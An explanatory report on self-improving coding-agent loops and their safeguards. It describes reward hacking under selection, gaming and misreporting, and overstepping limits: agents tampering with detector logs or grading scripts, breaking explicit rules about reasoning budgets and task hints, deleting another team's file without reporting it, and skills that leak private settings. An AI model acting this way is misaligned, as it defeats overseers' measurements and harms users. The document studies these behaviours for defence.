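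4. The improver compares these runs with the reference. It combines the edits that seem to have helped, revises them or keeps the old harness, and must tie each decision to something it observed.
5. The agent attempts the task with the resulting harness and hands in its work.

The agent can recognize some improvements without an answer key. In one coding task, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so none of them ran. After an edit prohibited this, its score rose from 60 to 100. In a professional task, the agent hadn't compared figures across its source files or reopened the documents it produced. After edits that made it do both, the score rose from 43.1 to 77.8. The researchers used these scores only to evaluate the loop, which had no access to them.

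After each task, the improver stores in a library the harness it adopted and a note on what it learned. Each new task starts with the standard harness, but the improver can consult the library.

A larger version starts with five reference runs, tries ten altered harnesses and builds five combined ones, for 20 runs in all. A selector, also Opus 4.8, then picks one result without being told which harness produced it. The table shows average scores with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, as the starting harness.

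| Task agent's model and benchmark | Standard harness | Harness², 4 runs per task | Harness², 20 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, WorkBuddy-Bench (code, web and office work) | 64.2 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| GLM-5, JobBench (professional tasks) | 20.6 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| GLM-5, Harvey LAB (legal work) | 59.6 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, WorkBuddy-Bench | 72.4 | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, JobBench | 31.5 | 36.0 | 39.0 |
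| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Harvey LAB | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.5 |

Scores also rose in every case with Codex as the starting harness, though some gains were too small to distinguish from noise. GLM-5, for example, gained only 1.2 points on JobBench with four runs. Some of the extra gain with 20 runs may come from having several results to choose from.

The strongest evidence for testing edits by running them comes from an experiment in which the improver rewrote the harness with no test runs and no library. Gemini's score fell from 73.4 to 63.2 on the coding tasks and from 69.9 to 65.0 on the web tasks. Opus evidently couldn't predict which edits would help by reasoning alone.

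A comparison of runs, interpreted by a model, replaces the grader. The comparison provides outside evidence about what changed, but Opus still decides whether the change was good. Xu and colleagues state that these comparisons don't verify correctness. For example, an agent might check its figures more carefully after an edit and still use the wrong formula.

An analysis of nine failures shows two weaknesses of a model judge. In one coding task, the selector chose a result that scored 55 over one that scored 95. In other cases, the altered harnesses all relied on the same false assumption. Comparing their runs couldn't reveal it, and the score fell by 2 to 11 points.

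The improver doesn't have to be a stronger model than the task agent. In another experiment, each of five models filled both roles, and all five improved on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 gained between 3.0 and 5.5 points. A model can therefore judge its own work well enough to guide useful edits when it can see the effects of those edits.

The JobBench scores call for caution because Opus 4.8 also did the final grading. It used a rubric that the improver hadn't seen, but it may have favored work shaped by its own edits. Another Claude model scored the legal tasks. The WorkBuddy-Bench gains are more convincing because that benchmark combines hidden tests and other automatic checks with Gemini's judgments.

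### Harness-of-Harness: a separate tester

Another approach is to keep the agent's own tests but give them less authority. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, September 2026) does this with agents that build whole programs from a written description. Its system repeatedly runs the same model in three roles: a planner chooses the next small improvement, a developer writes the code, and a tester evaluates the result.

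The developer tests its work after each meaningful change, so it can trace a fault to something it did recently. Passing these tests means only that the work is ready for the tester. The tester starts in a separate session with a frozen copy of the program, which it can run and inspect but not change. It derives its own list of claims to check from the original description and the current plan. A claim counts as verified only if a record, such as a screenshot or a replay of the program in use, supports it. Any other claim goes back to the planner as a gap.

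In a game, for example, the developer may report that the player can now win. The tester plays to the end, sees no result screen, and records the problem with a screenshot. The planner then makes adding the screen a target for the next round.

Yan and colleagues evaluated the system on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, in which agents build playable games. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 49.6 after one ordinary pass and 71.5 after three rounds of the system's planning, development and testing. Asking the agent to continue for three ordinary passes raised its score only to 58.2. Two rounds of the full system scored 64.8 and used fewer tokens than those three passes. The system also improved the results of two other agents and did better than a single ordinary pass on two other benchmarks.

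It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the tester's independence. When the planner no longer received the test evidence, the score after three rounds fell from 71.5 to 65.2, so the evidence matters. But no reported variant replaced the tester with the developer's own tests, which would have isolated the value of separating the two roles. Each score also comes from only one run per task.

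The tester is a fresh copy of the same model, so it may share the developer's blind spots. But it uses the finished program as a player would, and the rule about records prevents it from relying on the developer's report alone. It can still miss a decline. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program, one configuration's score fell from 53.6 after the second round to 52.7 after the third. The loop couldn't detect this drop because Yan and colleagues kept all benchmark scores out of it.

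Harness-of-Harness improves a product, not itself. The model, the underlying harness and the instructions for the three roles stay fixed while the program and the evidence about it change. In one demonstration, the system worked on a shooting game for 70 rounds and closed 65 of 81 recorded problems, with the same agent configuration throughout. A self-modifying loop could use the same division of roles by treating its own harness as the product. The tester would then need to judge how well an agent works with that harness, which usually takes many tasks rather than one finished program.

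## How a loop comes to select for the wrong thing

A loop can select for the wrong thing even when its grader reports every result correctly. Suppose a loop scores the online shop's coding agent by how often the shop's tests pass after the agent has worked on a task. Some tests sometimes fail because the network is slow, so the improver adds an instruction to turn on automatic retries for unreliable tests. The score rises, so the loop keeps the instruction. Later, the agent works on a fault that, in 30% of test runs, charges the customer twice. With retries on, the test gets three tries and passes 97% of the time, so the fault stays in the shop's code.

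No copy of the agent tried to cheat. Retries are a common fix for unreliable tests, and the tests did pass. But the developer wanted a working shop, and passing tests were only a sign of that. Raising a score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose is called reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, which they quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

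### The argument in four premises

Goodhart's law doesn't explain how a loop goes wrong. For that, we need four premises:

1. The score differs from the purpose.
2. Some edits raise the score without serving the purpose.
3. The selection rule can't tell these edits from real improvements.
4. Later versions inherit the edits that the loop keeps.

If all four conditions hold, the loop accumulates edits that exploit the score, whatever the agent intends. A program that proposed edits at random would have the same problem, because the harm comes from which edits the loop keeps. The agent may still improve overall. A loop that adopts ten real improvements and two exploits might produce a much better agent, though the exploits would inflate its score.

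Sometimes the score and the purpose are almost the same. If a mathematician only wants a valid proof of a particular statement, a proof checker measures exactly that, and there is nothing to exploit except a fault in the checker. In coding tasks, the score rarely matches the purpose this closely. Even if the purpose is just to make a program faster, someone has to time it on a particular computer with particular data, and it may later run under other conditions.

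Even if few edits exploit this gap, they can make up a large share of the ones a loop keeps, because it tries many edits and keeps only a few. Exploits may be rare, since honest work is often the easiest way to raise a good score. Zhang and colleagues found no copied solutions in the main runs of their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

Developers can also add hidden tests, a critic model or a person who reads every edit. These checks catch exploits, but any check that helps decide which edits survive becomes part of the selection rule, and the exploits that remain are the ones it misses. A person reading the retry instruction would probably have approved it. Better checks can make exploits much rarer, but the score still can't show how many are left.

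Finally, exploits tend to survive later edits. Deleting an exploit lowers the score, so the loop rejects the deletion, whereas a useless rule can be deleted without changing the score. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tools are also seldom deleted or overwritten, because evolution "almost never selects for capability reduction". An exploit loses this protection if the loop moves to new tasks on which the exploit doesn't raise the score.

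### What more copies do

Suppose 5% of proposed edits exploit the score. A single copy that proposes one edit then finds an exploit 5% of the time. If 20 copies each propose one edit independently, the chance that at least one of them finds an exploit is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

One copy working for 20 rounds would have the same chance. But with parallel copies, the exploit competes directly with 19 other edits, and the outcome depends on how much each raises the score.

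Suppose another 10% of edits are real improvements worth two points each, and the remaining 85% change nothing. In every round, the loop keeps the edit with the highest score, provided it beats the current version. If we ignore random variation in the scores, exploits make up the following share of the edits that the loop keeps:

| Points gained by an exploit | One copy | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
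| 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% |

Extra copies favor whichever kind of edit raises the score most, so they don't always make the problem worse. An exploit worth six points wins every round in which it appears, but a one-point exploit wins only if none of the 20 copies has found a real improvement, and usually at least one has.

Exploits may often have an advantage over real improvements, which have to make the agent better at difficult work and usually help with only some of the tasks. An exploit that changes how the tests are scored can raise the score on all of them at once.

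The calculation assumes that the copies propose edits independently, but copies of one model tend to propose similar ones. This makes them less likely to find an obscure exploit and more likely to find an obvious one several times. If the loop merges edits from several variants, it can also adopt an exploit that would have lost if the variants had competed.

Running more copies also means more work gets scored, which gives the agents more chances to learn what the grader rewards. Anthropic ran an experiment in which automated researchers sent predictions to a remote program for scoring, and found that unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. A cap on submissions helped only when it was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

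### Five kinds of failure

An edit can raise the score in the wrong way, or do damage that the score doesn't reflect. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern the shop's coding agent.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits written for known test tasks | An instruction names the files where the test bugs are | New tasks |
| Changed test conditions | The agent turns on automatic retries | Running the tests with the original settings |
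| Interference with measurement | A new log format hides failed commands from the program that counts them | An independent record of the commands |
| Compliance without quality | The grader's checklist asks for a new test with every fix, so the agent writes tests that check almost nothing | Planting a fault to see whether the tests catch it |
| Loss of a property nobody scored | The agent stops asking before it deletes data | Measuring that property separately |

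Edits written for known tasks are a form of overfitting. In the most blatant cases, the agent gets hold of the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in real use. In a subtler case, an earlier method added 730 words to a harness to restate how a legal benchmark grades its tasks. Those instructions are hard to classify because they may also be good advice for legal work.

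Changed test conditions can be hard to classify too. AIDE², Weco's system for improving a research agent, had a faulty scoring script for one of its tasks. If one test case failed, the script crashed on all the others. Srikanth and colleagues found that the final agent, AIDE-85, contained a small patch that prevented the crash. They point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But this also means that code the loop could rewrite could affect how the loop graded it. A harmful patch that raised the grade by the same amount would have passed the same selection rule.

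Self-improving programs have interfered with their own measurement since the early days of the field. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, rated how useful each rule was. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, one rule got a nearly perfect rating without discovering anything important. It added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

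When a grader looks for signs of good work, agents often produce those signs without doing good work. An agent can satisfy a checklist that requires a test, a cited source and an explanation of its decision while doing all three badly. The problem is worse when the grader is a model biased toward its own work, since it may accept a poor explanation that resembles one it would have written.

The last failure can happen without an exploit, when an edit makes the agent better at its tasks but damages something the score leaves out. For example, the unrestricted loop in Xia and colleagues' experiment raised the score on its own tasks but more than doubled the number of tokens per attempt. Readability can suffer as well. Srikanth and colleagues describe the agents that AIDE² produced as complex and difficult to interpret, and can't tell whether some components still do anything or are just left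 over from earlier rounds.

An agent can even lose a skill it was once scored on. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents updated their skills on one subject after another. Their performance in algebra kept falling as they moved on to later subjects. A method designed to preserve old abilities prevented much of the decline.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues saw interference with measurement when they used DGM to fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes hallucinated tool calls when its context grew very long, writing out an imaginary command and result without running anything. In one log, the agent reported that six tests had passed, but it had never run them.

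The researchers scored each variant on three SWE-bench tasks, with 2 as the highest score. A variant could earn up to one point per task for having no invented tool calls in its log. If the log had no invented calls, the variant could earn up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. A program searched the logs for signs of invented calls, and the agents couldn't see its code while editing themselves.

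After 150 iterations, one variant had reached a score of 1.67 through a series of edits that improved how the agent recorded its tool use and removed invented calls from its text. Another had a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it still invented tool calls. It had changed the records that the detector relied on, so the detector no longer flagged the invented calls. The agent had instructions not to change that part of the records.

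A loop that selected only by score would have kept the false solution over the partial but real one. Continuing would also have had little point, since no later variant could score higher. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by examining the edit.

This kind of reward hacking happened more often when the agents could see the detection code, so hiding the code helped but didn't eliminate the problem. The case doesn't show how common such edits are, because it comes from one search with only three tasks.

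It is also unclear whether the model was trying to deceive the detector. The comments in the edit describe a switch to a more structured format, which is a common kind of tidying among programmers. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it may not have known that doing so would raise its score. The result for the loop is the same whether or not it knew.

### False speedups in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether agents that AIDE² had selected for their results on hidden data would still produce false gains. They gave the agents a kind of work that the loop hadn't used, speeding up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors.

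An agent could time each kernel only by itself, on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the finished kernel into a neural network training program and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a false gain if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but either lost over half of its speedup during training or crashed. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, averaging the speedups over three runs.

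| Agent | Share of combinations with a false gain |
|---|---|
| The original agent | 55% |
| AIDE-47, from the middle of the search | 39% |
| AIDE-85, the final agent | 32% |
| The agent that Weco's engineers developed | 39% |

The rate fell during the search, although nobody had selected for this. The hidden grades may explain part of the fall. An agent that improved only its public score gained nothing from them, so the loop favored agents whose solutions also worked on other data. AIDE-85 also includes a reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the loop's edits made the difference.

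The result is encouraging but not very precise. False gains fell from 21 of the 38 combinations (55%) to 12 (32%), and AIDE-85 produced only three fewer than the engineers' agent. An agent that sped up fewer kernels would also have a lower rate. Nearly a third of the combinations still produced a false gain.

Some of these false gains aren't cheating in the ordinary sense. A kernel tuned for the test input may be an honest attempt that doesn't work well elsewhere. But a loop that kept edits based on the isolated timings would reward that kernel as well as actual cheating.

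The test follows the design of *SpecBench* (2026), which includes an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. That study analyzed thousands of attempts by agents to improve code step by step, using three leading models in five configurations. The agents' visible scores rose without any real gain in 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the optimizations on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. The agents were improving other programs, not their own harnesses, but the results still support the premise that agents can easily find changes that raise a score without serving its purpose, at least when they see only a test that takes little compute.

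### Safety lost through memory, tools and workflow

Most loops that improve coding agents don't score whether the agent refuses harmful requests or protects private data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to these behaviors as an agent changes itself. They call unintended changes that lead to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution."

In the memory experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from a safety benchmark, both with and without the saved strategies in its context.

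The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organize an agent's steps. AFlow ran for 20 iterations to improve a workflow for solving short Python problems. The researchers tested the original and improved workflows on the same safety benchmark.

Both experiments also tested a simple remedy. One prompt instructed the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself. Another instructed the step that combines answers to pay attention to safety.

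| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With its new memory, the agent neither refused nor carried out the remaining 25% of requests, so refusals fell by more than successful harm rose. The remedies restored only some of the lost refusals. It is unclear how much of the change came from the saved strategies, since other long texts about coding might have had a similar effect.

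The improved workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at each request and chose among them, much as a coding agent might choose among several patches. The selection step favored detailed, complete answers, which put refusals at a disadvantage. In one case, it selected a program with working malicious communication over one that only printed a simulation.

If each attempt carries out a harmful request 54.4% of the time and the workflow always prefers such an attempt to a refusal, three independent attempts would lead it to carry out the request about 91% of the time (1 − 0.456³). The measured rate was 83.1%. Attempts by one model at the same request aren't independent, which would make the rate lower than 91%.

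Memory can also lead an agent to please users in harmful ways. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned high ratings even though it harmed the user or the business, while none did so without the history. A prompt like the one in the first memory experiment reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

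The researchers had written these histories themselves, so they also let one build up over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent's behavior stayed stable for 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its behavior suddenly became much less safe. Safety checks run only in the early rounds would have missed the change.

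To test the tools agents write, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, a careless tool could cause damage, for example by unpacking an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The average doesn't show how much of the risk came from saving tools, because the same models might have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

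Agents were even less careful with other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.28% of the time, which rose to 69.0% when it was prompted to assess each project's safety first. The models could evidently recognize much of the danger but didn't check for it unless told to.

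The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, but studies from 2026 have found similar problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) had agents build up memories from harmless household tasks alone and tested them with harmful requests after every 20 steps. The agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its original level of safety. In longer experiments of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

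When *MemEvoBench* (2026) took memories away, unsafe behavior fell substantially, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the stored text and not in the model. Stored text is easy to delete, but *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that unsafe effects can spread from the original experience into whatever the agent derives from it. Deleting a bad memory wouldn't remove a skill that the agent had already based on it.

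Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, followed this path from an experience to a skill to later harm. In their example, a user asks Claude Code to write a Git hook (a small program that Git runs automatically) that sends the project's local settings to a shared outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the usual Git hooks in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends private settings to that address, though this person said nothing about sending them.

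The study used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence began with nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, alternating in groups of three, and the agent updated its skills after every group. Three more harmless tasks followed in a new session, which carried over only the skills. The researchers had checked that an agent without the skills did all the harmless tasks safely, so they could attribute any harm in the new session to the skills.

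One study tested Claude Code, Codex and two other agents, all running the same model, with several methods of updating skills. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and method, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session. The updates made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased the harm done on malicious tasks in 17. A selection rule based only on useful work would often have kept updates that made the agents more dangerous.

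Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by checking skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. In the new session, the rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but some useful steps disappeared along with the unsafe ones. A second version, which kept a repaired skill only if it still worked on a few harmless tasks, reduced harm almost as much and lost little usefulness.

Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and the researchers had chosen attack patterns they already knew could work, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would run into this. They do show that an agent can pick up a harmful action in one conversation and repeat it in a later one for someone who never asked for it.

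### How often current agents cheat

If agents often cheat on ordinary tasks, a loop will have many exploits to select from. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

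| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

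Cheating rates vary very widely between models, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But even a low rate can add up across many copies. If each of 100 copies had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about 55% of rounds. This is only an illustration, since the real rate depends on the task, and most of a model's cheating may come from a few scenarios.

Gray Swan's agents perform set tasks and don't rewrite the instructions for their next run, so the figures can't show whether cheating would increase over many rounds of selection. A model that rarely cheats under its usual instructions might cheat more often after a loop has rewritten them.

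A loop could still have the other failures even if its model never cheated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts going outside the scope of a task, or doing something the rules forbid, as cheating. Instructions that fit the quirks of a benchmark aren't cheating in this sense, and neither is a file of coding tips that happens to make the agent refuse fewer harmful requests.

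## Keeping the test outside the agent's reach

The simplest protection against reward hacking is to tell the agent not to do it. The developer Henry Pan (megadragon9 online) tried this and described the result in *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026). The post is one developer's record, including the failures. For about six weeks, Pan had an AI agent revise a harness for tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The harness was run with three models in turn: GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek v4 Flash.

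### Rules that lasted two and a half hours

Pan gave the improver written rules in the style of autoresearch. Under these rules, it had to keep trying variants until Pan interrupted it. It was not allowed to write instructions tailored to the wording, file names or expected results of particular tasks, or to change the model, the provider or the reasoning budget, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers.

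Pan came back two and a half hours later and found that the improver had broken both prohibitions. It had raised the reasoning setting from "low" to "medium". It had also added code that searched each task description for phrases that identified particular tasks. If the description mentioned `/app/summary.csv`, the harness supplied the dates that counted as the last seven days and the last 30 days. Another function detected a typesetting task and specified which file the model should edit.

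Extra reasoning may well help with new tasks, but that gain comes from more computing, not a better harness. The hints don't help on any other task. Nothing in the setup enforced the rules, so a variant that broke them could still win.

### Three versions of the acceptance rule

At first, the loop adopted a variant if it solved more tasks than the current version, the baseline. Early experiments used only four or five tasks, so one lucky success could decide the outcome. A variant can also score a higher total even if it fails a task that the baseline solved. In Pan's example, a variant solves two tasks that the baseline failed but fails a Git repair that the baseline had managed, so the total rises by one and the loop adopts the variant.

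Pan therefore switched to comparing results task by task, requiring a variant to solve every task the baseline had solved and at least one more. This is stricter than the regression test in Self-Harness, which counts passes over a whole group of tasks, so a newly solved task can make up for one the variant no longer solves.

The new rule was too sensitive to chance. In one stretch, it rejected 217 candidates for failing a task that the baseline had solved. Pan thinks some of these were probably real regressions, but noise alone can produce a long run of rejections. Suppose the baseline has solved eight tasks, and an equally good variant solves each of them 90% of the time. The variant will solve all eight only 43% of the time. If the baseline also happened to solve two more tasks that such agents solve only 20% of the time, the variant's chance of solving all ten falls below 2%.

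In the third version, Pan ran 12 to 14 tasks several times each and checked whether the difference was statistically significant. This is a better rule, but running 14 tasks five times each takes 70 runs per variant, compared with five in the early experiments.

No acceptance rule can make up for poor proposals. In one series, the harness grew by 55% and all 57 variants scored below the baseline. If all 58 versions, including the baseline, had been equally good and Pan had tested them equally often, the baseline would have scored highest about 2% of the time. The added code probably did harm, though one early mistake could account for many of the low scores if later variants inherited it.

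### A fixed supervisor

Pan concluded that an agent can propose a single useful change, but that continuous self-improvement is "mostly an experiment-systems problem". The loop needs a reliable way to decide which changes to build on, so Pan put a fixed supervisor program in charge of the experiments.

With a supervisor of this kind, the improver only proposes changes, and it can see and edit only certain files. A program that the improver can't edit launches the trials, applies the acceptance rule and keeps the record. The model settings, tasks and tests stay fixed.

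Such a program would easily catch the changed reasoning setting, one of the two early violations, by comparing the setting before and after an edit. The hints, the other violation, are harder to catch because they were in the file that builds the prompt, which the improver has to edit to do its job. Catching them requires reading the edit, as the critic model in RRSI does, or testing it on tasks the improver hasn't seen.

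Pan's supervisor stopped 15 of 1,211 loops, and 13 of 1,119 reviews needed correction. Both rates are a little over 1%, so the system could run for a long time with few interruptions. But the counts exclude any violations the supervisor missed, and they don't show how many of the 15 stops were necessary. We also can't tell how much the supervisor helped without a similar series of unsupervised loops for comparison. The counts don't show that the harness got better, either. In a comment on the post, Pan calls it a systems write-up that is "not intended as a benchmark claim".

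### A grader that the improver can't edit

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what a frozen grader prevents. The agents had three machine-learning jobs, such as training a program to classify images. They could cheat by changing the code that calculated the score or by reading the test data during training.

An agent could edit the grading script in its workspace, but the system calculated the score with a clean copy kept elsewhere. A separate protection blocked access to the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried both to tamper with the grading script and to read the test data, with 120 runs per setup for each of two models. The results were the same for both models.

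| Protection | Attacks that falsified the score | Attacks that read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked grader | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary agents were then told to improve the score, without any suggestion that they cheat. They tried to change the grading code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the grader eliminated the false scores.

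The figure of one half is poor evidence about current agents, because the study tested TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, both weak by today's standards, and counted any change to the grading script as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The scripted attacks are more informative because they show that locking the grader and hiding the data solve separate problems.

Locking the grader raised the median running time by about 25% to 31% with ordinary agents. The full protection added about 2% with a control agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to extra evaluations and trusted checks when agents change the code.

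### Hidden tasks

A locked grader would still have given full credit for the hints from Pan's improver, because the model did produce the right files. Hidden tasks catch this kind of edit. In one task on RSI-Bench, a benchmark for self-improvement, an agent develops a harness on visible tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a verifier then runs the harness on 20 sealed tasks. Both sets contain the same mix of task types, so real improvements should carry over, but a hint about `/app/summary.csv` would not help.

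The improver can't learn from its failures on hidden tasks, and a small hidden set measures performance imprecisely. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, the standard error on 20 tasks is 11 percentage points, so a harness could easily gain or lose two tasks by chance. A larger set is more precise, but someone has to write the tasks or take them from the set used for development. Hidden tasks also become less reliable as a test the more they are used, so developers have to replace them.

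### Version history and rollback

Some bad edits will pass every test, so a loop needs a way to undo them. If it saves each accepted edit as a separate Git commit, a developer can return to any earlier version. The history can also help the improver. Haldar's *Meta-Harness* describes a system that keeps earlier harnesses in folders with their scores and logs. The improver searches these files for the causes of past failures before proposing the next harness.

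Storing the versions takes almost no resources, but finding the edit to undo can take a lot of computation. *Agentic Harness Engineering* lists this among the main difficulties of automatic improvement, since an edit's effect is "hard to attribute to the next round's outcomes". Suppose performance has fallen by two points somewhere in the last ten edits. A developer can find the edit responsible in about four steps by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the list. But detecting a two-point difference may take nine runs of a whole benchmark for each version tested.

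AlphaSignal's newsletter guide *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* recommends deciding beforehand what will stay fixed while the harness changes, including the model, the tools, the evaluator, the permissions and how the benchmark tasks are divided. This makes it easier to find what caused a change in results, but it also rules out improvements that need two parts to change together, such as a new tool and a new permission to use it.

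Rollback only restores files. It can't recall an email or recover a customer's deleted data, and it may leave behind notes the agent saved outside the repository. An agent with full access to Git can also rewrite the history, so the supervisor should keep a copy the agent can't reach.

### Human approval for wider permissions

Some edits are too risky to test first and undo later. An improver might give the agent internet access, a password, or permission to delete files without asking. The score could rise because the agent completes more tasks, while the danger might not appear in any test run. A person should approve such an edit before it takes effect.

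Requiring approval only for edits that widen permissions keeps the work manageable. At five minutes each, reviewing one edit from each of Pan's 1,211 loops would take a person about 100 hours. If only one edit in 50 widened permissions, reviewing just those would take about two hours. The loop still has to wait for an answer, so an overnight run may stop at midnight. People who receive many similar requests may also start approving them without reading.

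A program can detect a wider permission in a settings file, but an edit that uses existing permissions in a new way is harder to detect. Mao and colleagues give the example of a harmful skill that made Git send private settings to an outside address. The skill needed no new permission if the agent could already run commands and use the network. Worktrees in Claude Code also normally share standing approvals, so one careless approval can affect every copy.

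### What a frozen test gets wrong

A grader that can't be changed keeps any mistakes it has. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious defects in most of the tasks it examined, and a loop that used those tasks would reject some correct solutions every time.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) gives an example from data analysis, where agents often state their answer somewhere in a long report. A strict grader took the last number in the report as the answer. Changing it to look near certain keywords instead raised the share of correct answers it recognized by 60 percentage points. Neither the strict grader nor a more lenient one based on a language model passed any wrong answers in the study, so their only mistakes were rejecting correct ones. With the original strict grader, a loop could have raised the agent's score a great deal just by teaching it to put its answer at the end of the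 report.

Even a correct test stops being useful once every variant passes it. People can write harder tests, but this takes time. Some work, such as writing a research paper, may have no test to start from.

These are good reasons to let the criteria change, but the easiest way for an improver to raise its score is to write a grader that gives full marks to everything. Something outside the improver's control therefore has to decide whether a new grader is better than the old one.

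### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets graders evolve along with the agents they grade. Each variant in the archive contains agents that do the work, agents that grade it and an improver that can edit them all. The program that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed, much like the outer loop in Hyperagents.

The search proceeds in stages called epochs:

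1. One grader stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores all the work that needs its judgment.
2. Meanwhile, the improver creates new graders, and the system tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new grader takes over only if it has a better result on the anchor than the current one. A tie leaves the current grader in place.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader, because scores from two graders aren't comparable.

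To compare graders, the system uses a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If a grader has been right S times and wrong F times, the estimate is

best belief = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the results so far. Its 5th percentile is about 64% for a new grader with 9 right answers out of 10, and about 73% for a current grader with 80 out of 100. The current grader stays, because ten examples are too few to show that the new one is better.

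The anchor depends on the type of work being judged. For graders of research papers, it is a set of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. For graders of mathematical proofs, it is a set of proofs with human grades. For code reviewers on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, it is a set of patches that passed or failed the official tests.

A paper-writing experiment shows how a fixed grader can become useless. The writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted by a reviewer that never changed, but that reviewer agreed with the human decisions on only 78% of the anchor papers. When the system replaced reviewers, agreement rose to between 91% and 95%, although the margins of error were as large as 10 points. If the system kept the old scores after a replacement, outdated evidence built up and replacements eventually stopped.

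The gains in coding are less certain. Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that had an editable improver but a fixed evaluation. On DeepSWE, where both searches used GPT-6 Astra, the new system's agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the other agent solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, the new system led by three tasks out of 166. These coding experiments still used the executable tests, and the evolving reviewer only supplemented them.

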